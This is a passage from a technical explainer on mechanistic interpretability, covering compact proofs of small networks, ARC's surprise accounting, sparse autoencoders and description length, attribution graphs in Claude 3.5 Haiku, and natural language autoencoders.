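| Run every list | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Also simplify the attention step | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. After that, small further reductions in operations lose a lot of accuracy. The last column counts the numbers someone would still need to specify the network's behaviour, assuming the explanation's structure is correct. Even the last two proofs leave roughly 4,000 to 8,000 such numbers, though the layer sizes imply that the network has only 8,320 weights. By this measure, most of the network's detail remains unexplained, although "It attends to the largest number and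 copies it" is a good summary.

Gross and colleagues also found that explanations closer to the real network gave better guarantees. One group of proofs treats the attention matrix as a single simple pattern. In networks where this approximation was more accurate, proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy. However, even in the clearest case, the relationship accounted for only 41 per cent of the variation.

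The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors. A hundred independent errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, because they partly cancel. If a proof can't rule out that they all have the same sign, it has to allow for a total of 1. Multiplying matrices makes this worse. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) give an example in which the exact value of a quantity is about 1.8, but bounding it one matrix at a time gives about 97.

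Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors cancel. If so, a network could have a simple main mechanism and still have no short proof that it works. They suggest accepting arguments about typical behavior instead of requiring proofs about the worst case.

Yip and colleagues applied the same test to their integral. Without an explanation, bounding the MLP layer's output meant running the layer on every pair of inputs. With the integral, they obtained a useful bound in time proportional to the number of weights, which is about as fast as possible for a program that must read every weight.

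### Counting surprise

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, as test cases for understanding networks completely. ARC does not require proof. It treats an explanation as a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of the network's accuracy deduced from its structure rather than measured on examples.

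ARC judges these estimates in two ways. One is surprise accounting, which resembles the two-part message of MDL. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as guessing 1,000 coin tosses, which amounts to 1,000 bits. An explanation can remove most of that surprise, but it may itself rely on coincidences in the weights, and these count too. A check that had one chance in 2,048 of coming out as it did, for instance, adds 11 bits. The total is

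surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. For example, if only one in 2^40 weight settings would perform as well as the trained network, finding one takes 40 bits of optimisation.

The other test compares the estimate with one from random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and counts its mistakes. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that some mechanistic method, given suitable advice about the network, can always estimate at least as accurately as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC generally considers matching sampling an easier goal than full understanding.

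### Ten weights and 40 bits

The networks studied most by ARC read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. The smallest of them reads two numbers, so the correct output is the position of the smaller one. It has two hidden units and ten weights: two for the input, four between the hidden units and four for the output.

ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. After it reads both numbers, x₀ and x₁, one hidden unit holds x₁ − x₀ and the other holds x₀ − x₁, with any negative value replaced by zero. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0. The output weights turn these into scores of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the network correctly picks the 3.

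The trained network has the same pattern of signs, but its weights are less even. The difference between its two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on which of six regions the inputs fall in. In four regions, one input is always larger than the other, and it is enough for the right coefficient to be the larger one. The other two regions contain the line where the inputs are equal, so there the coefficients have to be nearly equal as well. They match to within about one part in 2,048, which implies a mistake about once in 2π × 2,048, or 13,000, pairs. This is very close to the measured rate.

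The surprise comes from three sets of checks:

- The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1 in size, account for 14 bits.
- Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions accounts for 4 bits.
- The near-equality of the coefficients in the other two regions accounts for 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

The explanation takes 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, a quarter of the 160 bits needed to list the ten weights at 16 bits each. Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation predicts the error rate so well. It also takes far less compute than sampling, which would need tens of thousands of inputs to reach the same precision.

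ARC concludes that it more or less fully understands this network, but its argument depends on the number of bits of optimisation that training used, which nobody has measured. ARC finds it plausible that the number is around 40, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal.

Checking every region is only practical for a tiny network. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the input, and the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits in the weights, making the explanation longer than the weights themselves.

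The next network takes three numbers as input, has 32 weights and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC shortened its analysis by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several regions. The resulting estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network too, but is less sure. The analysis also led to a hand-built version with 99.99 per cent accuracy.

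### The network with 432 weights

The third network takes ten numbers as input, has 16 hidden units and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC could not examine its regions one by one, so it looked for units with a recognisable role and found five such units.

Units 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the largest value before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. The other three units each hold a maximum minus the latest number. Unit 7's maximum covers all the numbers so far, unit 6's excludes the second-latest, and unit 1's excludes the third-latest.

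After the numbers 3, 9 and 7, unit 7 holds 9 − 7 = 2. Unit 6 leaves out the 9, so it holds 7 − 7 = 0. The difference between the two units shows that 9 is the largest number and 7 is the largest of the rest. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden units, which computes such a maximum for each of the ten positions and is right 99 per cent of the time.

The trained network is much harder to explain. Most of its other 11 units connect strongly to many units, and ARC could not match most of them to units in the hand-built version. The descriptions of the five units are also approximate, and ARC has not worked out how the errors combine. Above all, ARC cannot turn these findings into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. It has challenged others to find a method that matches sampling on this network, and says that success on most of the larger networks in the collection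 would be a major breakthrough.

Several readers have since analysed the network further. One found that four of the units closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100 per cent, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Switching off almost any unit made the network perform much worse, so an explanation can ignore few of its parts.

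A further analysis found that the hidden activations move along a spiral as the network reads more numbers, and that the output weights convert the position on the spiral into a position in the list. A correction about a quarter as large distinguishes cases where the largest number came first from those where the second largest did. Between large inputs, the same units tend to stay on, so several steps can be merged into one matrix. However, each of the 90 pairs of positions needs its own matrix.

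These accounts rely heavily on patterns that people observed while running the network. ARC's standard requires deducing the patterns from the weights and using them to calculate the accuracy. Nobody appears to have published a solution that does this.

### Estimating without sampling

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study networks that have random weights and receive inputs drawn from a bell curve. Their method estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running it on any input.

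The average output of a single hidden unit is easy to calculate. Suppose the unit computes ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂), where the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Then 3x₁ + 4x₂ follows a bell curve centered at zero with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so the average output is 5/√(2π), or about 2.

Later layers are harder, because the outputs of ReLU are no longer bell-shaped and depend on one another. The method therefore tracks cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution, and updates them layer by layer. The first cumulants give the averages, the next give the spread of each activation and how pairs vary together, and higher ones describe departures from a bell curve. Tracking more of them gives a better estimate but takes longer.

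For a network with n units in each layer, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best method needs time proportional to n/ε² for fixed depth and small enough ε. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments mostly used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

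The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 samples, it had a typical error of under 30 per cent for events with a probability of around one in 570,000, which that many samples would almost always miss. This ability is attractive given Hendrycks and Hiscott's concern about rare cases, but the events here were only unusually large outputs from random networks.

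The result shows that a program can estimate a network's average output without running it on examples, even when the network has no compact description. The weights are random, so they can't be summarized, and the program has to read all of them. It also avoids the worst-case assumptions that weakened the compact proofs, because errors in a wide random network usually cancel.

Training breaks the assumption behind this cancellation because it adjusts the weights together to produce a particular behaviour. Treating them as independent random numbers can then give the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues used their method to train a small network to imitate another, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps for this reason. They suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, and expect that finding the structured part will require information about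 how training went. They also don't know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep random networks, or on narrow ones when the estimate must be very precise, and the 432-weight network is narrow as well as trained.

### Why the explanations remain incomplete

The 432-weight network lacks a mechanistic explanation, but not because its description is too long. Its weights can be copied in full in 6,912 bits (16 bits each), less than a third of a page, and its task, finding the second-largest number in a list, can be summarized in a few lines of code.

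There is some reason to doubt that a tidy explanation exists. The hand-built solution uses 22 hidden units, so the trained network, which has only 16, can't implement it in the same form. The trained network may instead have learned rough versions of several features that share units. An explanation would then have to cover how these features interfere with one another, including why the network fails on 4.7 per cent of lists. But the spiral and the smaller correction that the readers found suggest that the densely connected units have more structure than ARC first found.

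The standards are also stricter than many purposes require. Anyone who knows how the max-of-four networks work can predict nearly all their answers, even though the short proof guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy. A failure to prove high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is wrong. But explanations judged by looser tests left out the middle layer of the modular addition networks, and Yip and colleagues worked out what it does partly because they were trying to meet the stricter standard.

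Immature methods seem to best explain at least some of the failures. The middle layer seemed opaque in 2023, but researchers had a one-line formula for it by the end of 2024. ARC argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complicated networks, compared with partly understanding very complicated ones. Still, several teams have worked on modular addition for years, and Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse a network that performs a single task.

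A language model can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a complete explanation would have to include how it does this. ARC therefore considers understanding its small networks practically a prerequisite for completely understanding a language model. A partial explanation could leave that ability out and still be useful for other questions.

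## How much of a large language model do features and circuits explain?

ARC has not managed to fully explain a network with 432 weights, so a full explanation of a model with billions is probably a long way off. Researchers who study large models mostly look for partial explanations. They rewrite the activations in terms of features that people can label, then trace how the features combine into circuits. It is unclear how much of a model's behaviour these explanations cover, or whether they are shorter than the numbers they replace.

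### More features than dimensions

Many units in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so single units are often poor candidates for features. One explanation is superposition, in which a model spreads each concept across many units because it has to represent more concepts than it has units (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

Two numbers can store three features, for example, if only one feature is on at a time. Three arrows of length 1, drawn from a single point and 120 degrees apart, can each represent a feature. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activation extends along that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is on, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the first feature's reading. If two features are on, each of those two has a reading of only 0.5. If all three are on, the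 arrows cancel and the information is lost.

Higher-dimensional spaces have much more room for nearly perpendicular directions. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so it can hold only 768 directions at exact right angles to one another. But two random directions in that space are typically close to perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is typically within about 0.04 of zero. A model can therefore store many thousands of features with little interference, as long as few are on at once.

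A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition. It is a separate network that learns from the activations at one place in a language model. Given an activation x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The list f gives the strength of each feature, and most of its entries are zero. The reconstruction x̂ is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its strength. These directions are the columns of W_dec, and together they form the SAE's dictionary. Training minimises

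‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i.

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, with a weight set by λ. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a loss with these two parts, but the second penalty also pushes every strength below its proper value. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided this by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero, so that training could focus on reducing the error.

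A person or another language model has to label each SAE feature by reading passages that activate it and guessing what they have in common. The guess can be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates on the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score on an automated test, although it also covers many passages where the feature doesn't activate.

### Counting the bits

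Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the minimum description length principle to SAEs. A sender transmits the decoder once, then a list of active features and their strengths for each token. With D features in the dictionary, L active features per token and B bits for each strength, the list takes at most about

L(B + log₂ D) bits.

A public sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on GPT-2 small describes the activations for each token using 65 of its 25,000 features. Identifying those features and recording the strength of each at 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits, nearly four times as many. But the SAE's description accounts for only 93 per cent of the variation in the activations.

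The dictionary contains 19.2 million numbers, or 38 megabytes at 16 bits each. The saving on each token makes up for this after about 77,000 tokens, so the SAE is a good way to shorten a long record of activations. It is less useful for shortening the network itself, because one such dictionary for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers would take up 461 megabytes, while the whole network takes up 248. Researchers often leave the dictionary's size out of their totals. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), for example, treats the SAE's parameters as shared infrastructure and counts only the bits needed to send the code.

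Someone who already has the network needs only about 16 bits per token, rather than 1,405, because the text and the weights determine the activations and only the next token has to be sent. As with the training recipe, the shortest message explains nothing. The SAE's message is longer but useful because people can read it. If each label has 60 characters, the 65 active labels fill more than a page for every token, and the labels for the whole dictionary fill 500 pages. At that length, labels for the 16 million features in Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, which covers a single layer of GPT-4, would fill 320,000 pages.

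Counting bits also helps to choose between SAEs, because sparsity alone can favour a useless dictionary. An SAE could give every possible activation its own feature, so that only one was active at a time. That is as sparse as possible, but the sender would need about 2,000 bits to identify the active feature, so the SAE would score badly on description length. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits, apparently because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds.)

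The same problem arises on a smaller scale when a dictionary contains features for combinations. Suppose "blue" and "square" each occur in 10 per cent of cases, independently. With one feature for each, recording which are present takes 0.94 bits per case. Adding a third feature for "blue square", and using the other two only when one property occurs alone, reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the code to 0.95 bits. But if blue things are square 90 per cent of the time, adding the combined feature shortens the code to 0.60 bits. Adding a combined feature always makes the code sparser, but shortens it only if the properties usually occur together.

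Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the principle on handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. Very sparse SAEs learned features that looked like entire digits from the training set, and dense ones learned small fragments. The SAE that gave the shortest description learned pen strokes, which many digits share.

A short code may not be readable, so they also require what they call independent additivity, which means that a reader can understand each feature separately and then combine the explanations. Without this condition, a reader of the GPT-2 dictionary might have to consider about 312 million pairs of features, as well as larger groups.

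Some concepts do not fit a single direction, such as the circles in the modular addition networks, which take two dimensions. An ordinary SAE might need many features to cover such a circle. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups dimensions into small blocks that switch on together. For the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, block codes took fewer bits than ordinary SAEs at the same error, across the dictionary sizes and sparsity levels it tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. Part of an SAE's description length therefore comes from the form of its dictionary, although this comparison used images and may not carry over to text.

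### What the reconstruction leaves out

A 7 per cent error in reconstructing the activations might be harmless, or it might remove information that the model's predictions depend on. To find out, researchers replace the original activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the predictions become.

Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their 16-million-feature SAE. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scores 98.2 per cent on an older measure, which compares the damage with the effect of setting the activations to zero. The compute comparison is more informative, because zeroing a whole layer's activations is so destructive that even a bad reconstruction scores well against it. By that standard, the features in 2024 missed much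 of what separated GPT-4 from a model trained with far less compute, even though the researchers had replaced only one layer's activations.

Larger SAEs have less error, but the error may never reach zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the error of SAEs of increasing size, and it fitted much better when it included a constant term, which is error that would remain at any size. They suggested that some of the activations might have a different kind of structure, or be noise. They also found that larger language models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

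In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the errors SAEs leave when reconstructing activations from models with 2 to 9 billion weights. They used linear regression to predict each error from the original activation. The regressions accounted for 15 to 72 per cent of the variation in the errors, depending on the SAE, and for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in the errors' size for most of the SAEs they tested. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

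The predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew, which suggests that it contained features they had not learned. The unpredictable part hardly changed in the middle layers if the number of active features stayed the same. A new SAE trained on this part reconstructed it badly and produced features that were harder to interpret. Yet leaving it out worsened the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so it is not just harmless noise.

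These results leave open whether the part that SAEs persistently miss has a short description. A circle or some other curved arrangement of activations might be simple to describe but hard for an SAE to represent. Engels and colleagues reduced the missing part somewhat by using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers, which suggests that the methods are responsible for some of it. For now, an explanation in terms of SAE features leaves a remainder unexplained, and that remainder affects the model's answers.

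### Different dictionaries for the same activations

If a model computed with a single set of features, we might hope that every good SAE would find it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes. Adding some features from a larger SAE to a smaller one improved its reconstructions, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Other features repeated what the smaller SAE already had, and adding them made its reconstructions worse unless they replaced the older versions.

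Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the dictionary of the first. It broke a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others, so the features in the first dictionary are not indivisible. They conclude that the right dictionary size depends on what the researcher wants to do, and they do not know whether a uniquely correct set of features exists.

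The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They counted two features as the same if their directions for reading the activation and their directions for reconstructing it both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between pairs of SAEs with 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features had a match. With nine smaller SAEs on a model with 160 million weights, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a sensible label does not show that the model relies on the feature.

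The 2026 figures are more encouraging, at least for a small model. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most features reappeared in either nearly all runs or almost none.

Removing the stable features did far more damage to both the reconstructions and the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones, even though the researchers removed four unstable features for every stable one. They chose that ratio to make the comparison fair, because unstable features were active less than half as often. Labels mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones, which more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

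The directions of the unstable features changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Two pairs of axes can likewise describe every point in the same plane even if no axis in one pair matches an axis in the other. Some of the disagreement between SAEs is of this kind, and describing the whole region instead of individual directions would avoid it.

The difference between 75 and 30 per cent probably reflects the size of the models and dictionaries, among other things. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries had less in common, so reproducibility may be worse for the largest models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that SAEs can behave well without having reproducible features. However, Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs largely from stable features without making reconstruction less accurate.

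### Tracing one answer

A list of features describes what the model represents at one point but not how it gets from the question to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trace these steps with attribution graphs. They first replace the model's MLP layers with a network of features called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs the activation it receives, a transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and approximates that layer's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one.

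The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To leave out trivial predictions, the researchers used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. The mismatches occur partly because each layer's errors affect later layers.

The replacement is also much larger than what it replaces. With 17 MLP layers, a feature writes to nine layers on average, so it has ten lists of numbers, one for its input and one for each layer it writes to. Each list is as long as the residual stream is wide. Ten million features would have 100 million lists, while the original's MLP layers contain about 540,000 if they have the usual proportions and the residual stream is 4,000 numbers wide. The replacement's advantage is that only about a hundred features are active for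 each token.

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add corrections for the replacement's errors and copy the original model's attention patterns. The result matches the original's output exactly on that prompt, but only because of these corrections, so the match doesn't show whether the two use the same mechanism.

They then draw a graph with a node for each active feature, input token, correction and likely output. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

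A = a_s · w,

where a_s is the strength of s and w is the total weight of the direct connections from s to t. The edges leading into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature had a strength of 4 and a connection of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, for example, it would contribute 2.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges takes about 490,000 bits if each edge lists its two ends and an 8-bit strength. That is 20 pages for one output token, without labels. People then group similar features by hand to get a diagram with a few boxes.

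Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin was active at the same time.

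The team tested the account by editing the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, because the edit would probably not have produced California's capital if the model had memorised the sentence about Dallas.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model they understand. They describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanisms involved. With 30 million features, the replacement model still had an average reconstruction error of about 22 per cent. The graphs also show what information attention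 carries from one token to another, but not why the model attended to those tokens. In Huang and colleagues' copying tasks, finding the right token is most of what the model has to do.

Researchers at five organisations have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. But the method applies to one prompt at a time, and a description of the weights would have to cover all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read general rules from the connections between features, although superposition made this difficult. Many pairs of features are strongly connected but never active together, so their connections have no effect in practice. The researchers could filter out most of these connections by checking which features occur together in real text. The resulting description therefore depends on the data as well as the weights, and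 a connection that looks irrelevant on ordinary text might matter on an unusual input.

### Addition by rules of thumb

The length of an explanation also depends on the kind of mechanism it describes. A language model that adds two-digit numbers might use a neat procedure, as small networks trained only on addition do, or it might use many partial rules.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined individual units in several language models solving arithmetic problems. They found that each important unit responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the probability of the answers that fitted it. No single rule was enough to solve a problem, but together the rules accounted for most of the models' correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination a "bag of heuristics".

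Ameisen and colleagues saw something similar when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the total. Another represented the last digit of the total as 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. If the total is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers, the estimate of the total changed but the path for the last digit did not. When they suppressed the feature for 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five.

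These rules are longer than the one-line program for addition but shorter than a table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A table of 100 entries is enough for the last digit, for example. Ameisen and colleagues found 2,931 features that were prominent in two-digit addition in their 18-layer model, so an explanation in terms of individual features would be long for such a simple task.

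There may be a shorter description. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, looked for waves in the way language models represent numbers. They found patterns that track a number's overall size and its remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100, and keeping only these patterns preserved much of the models' accuracy. This is close to McCracken and colleagues' account of small addition networks, in which several imprecise clues narrow the answer down to one number. The thousands of separate rules that appear at the level of features might therefore be a few regular patterns with some exceptions. But Ameisen and colleagues also found features that the waves do not describe, such as one for totals that start with 9.

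Addition is unusual because it has a simple rule that a model could learn. The model's messy implementation of addition supports Wolfram's suspicion that training keeps whatever works, but the individual pieces are far easier to understand than his cellular automata.

### Making the mechanism simpler

Researchers can train a model that has fewer connections to explain, instead of searching for a readable account of an ordinary one. A team at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025). The team forced almost all the weights to be zero during training, so each unit was connected to only a few others. For a set of simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without making it fail.

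One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow every step of the resulting circuit. One unit detects quotation marks, another records whether they are single or double, and an attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

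The main drawback is that the sparse models needed between 100 and 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. The team also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than in a modern commercial model. The experiment shows that a network can do some language tasks with a short mechanism, but it does not establish that ordinary models contain hidden versions of the same mechanisms. The team reported early attempts to link the two kinds of model.

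Parameter decomposition starts from a network that someone has already trained and divides up its weights instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write the weights as a sum,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C,

and look for components that meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, each input should need as few of them as possible, and each should be simple. The researchers present this as a way to minimise the description length of the network's mechanisms.

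The sum of the components describes every weight, so it need not be shorter than the weights themselves. But an explanation of how the network handles a particular input can be much shorter. If a network had 10,000 components and used 20 to produce a typical answer, the reader could ignore the other 9,980. Decomposing the weights also avoids a weakness of SAEs, which divide up the activations without showing how the weights produce them.

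The method recovered the right components in toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, but it required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. A later version, stochastic parameter decomposition (2025), worked on networks that were somewhat larger but still small. These results support the idea that weights can be divided into parts that are understandable separately, but they are too limited to show that this is true of a large language model.

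### When a simplified model meets new inputs

All these methods discard details that seem to have little effect. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection about rare cases applies here, because a detail that has little effect on familiar inputs can have a large effect on unfamiliar ones. Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*.

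Researchers trained transformers on tasks such as matching nested brackets, holding back some kinds of input for testing. They then simplified the trained models by keeping only the directions in which the activations varied most, or by grouping similar activations together. The simplified models closely matched the originals on inputs like those in training, but less closely on new kinds of input, such as brackets with unfamiliar structures or deeper nesting. The simplified model sometimes failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly, though in other cases it did better.

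Suppose, for example, that a model has a direction that becomes active only when brackets are nested more than ten deep. If such nesting is rare in the training data, the direction accounts for very little of the variation, and a method that keeps only the directions accounting for the most variation will drop it. The simplified model will then work on most text but fail when brackets are nested more than ten deep.

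The same could happen with an SAE. If a feature matters for one token in ten million, reconstructing it slightly improves the average loss, but using that part of the dictionary for a common feature improves it more. Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable features have little effect is also an average over ordinary text, so a few of them could still matter a lot in unusual situations.

Friedman and colleagues' results show that when a simplification closely matches a model on familiar inputs, this is weak evidence that it will match on unfamiliar ones. They used small models and fairly crude simplifications, so their results do not show that every simplification must fail. An explanation should still make predictions about inputs that researchers did not use to find it. Lindsey and colleagues' swap from Texas to California is a modest example, because it tested the explanation in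 a situation that never arises when the model runs normally.

### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

By late 2025, results like these had led some prominent researchers to change their goals. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that they had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now prefer to choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task to stand in for it, and try the simplest methods first. They see no reason to use an SAE if asking the model questions or training a simple classifier on its activations works as well.

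Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's features and also worked on weight-sparse transformers, replied a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that complete understanding is still worth pursuing and cited the sparse circuits as a sign of progress. He compared looking inside a network to using a debugger, which lets a programmer inspect a running program instead of guessing from its output.

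Both sides accept that current methods explain only part of a large model. They disagree more about what to do next than about the evidence. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the pragmatic and ambitious approaches as separate research orientations, each with its own goals and assumptions.

Nanda's approach does not depend on a large model having a short mechanistic explanation. A classifier that reliably detects one kind of dangerous request would be useful even if the rest of the model remained unexplained. But its developers would have to show that it also works on unfamiliar inputs. A mechanistic explanation could help if it revealed when the classifier would fail.

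Gao's approach depends more on the mechanism being manageable. The evidence so far is encouraging for simple tasks and for small models trained to be sparse, but much less so for ordinary large models. A shorter account in terms of better units may still exist. People with a narrower question can try to bypass features and circuits, for example with natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into sentences.

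## Can a network's momentary state be summarised in words?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in a few short passages of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each description covers the activation at one layer and one token, so it summarises the network's momentary state rather than its weights. People can read it without looking up any features, but the training process never checks whether it is true.

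### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the network under study. The first, the verbaliser, gets a prompt asking it to describe a vector. A language model converts every token of its prompt into a list of numbers before the first layer, and the NLA replaces the list for one placeholder token with the activation. The verbaliser then writes four or five passages about the activation.

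The second model, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the passages, without the original input, and produces a new list of numbers. Training tries to make this list match the activation by minimising the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where h is the activation, z is the text and AR(z) is the reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary backpropagation, but its error can't be backpropagated to the verbaliser through the discrete words that the verbaliser chooses. The verbaliser is therefore trained by reinforcement learning. It writes several texts about the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

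The formula doesn't require readable English. In some early runs, the verbaliser drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. It read snippets of text and guessed what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. In the main phase of training, they penalised the verbaliser for moving far from the style of those summaries.

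The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs scored between 0.3 and 0.4 after learning from the summaries and between 0.6 and 0.8 at the end, so at least a fifth of the variation was still missing. ceselder, in *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, reports a similar result for an open model, with a rise from 0.53 to about 0.78.

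### Changing a planned rhyme

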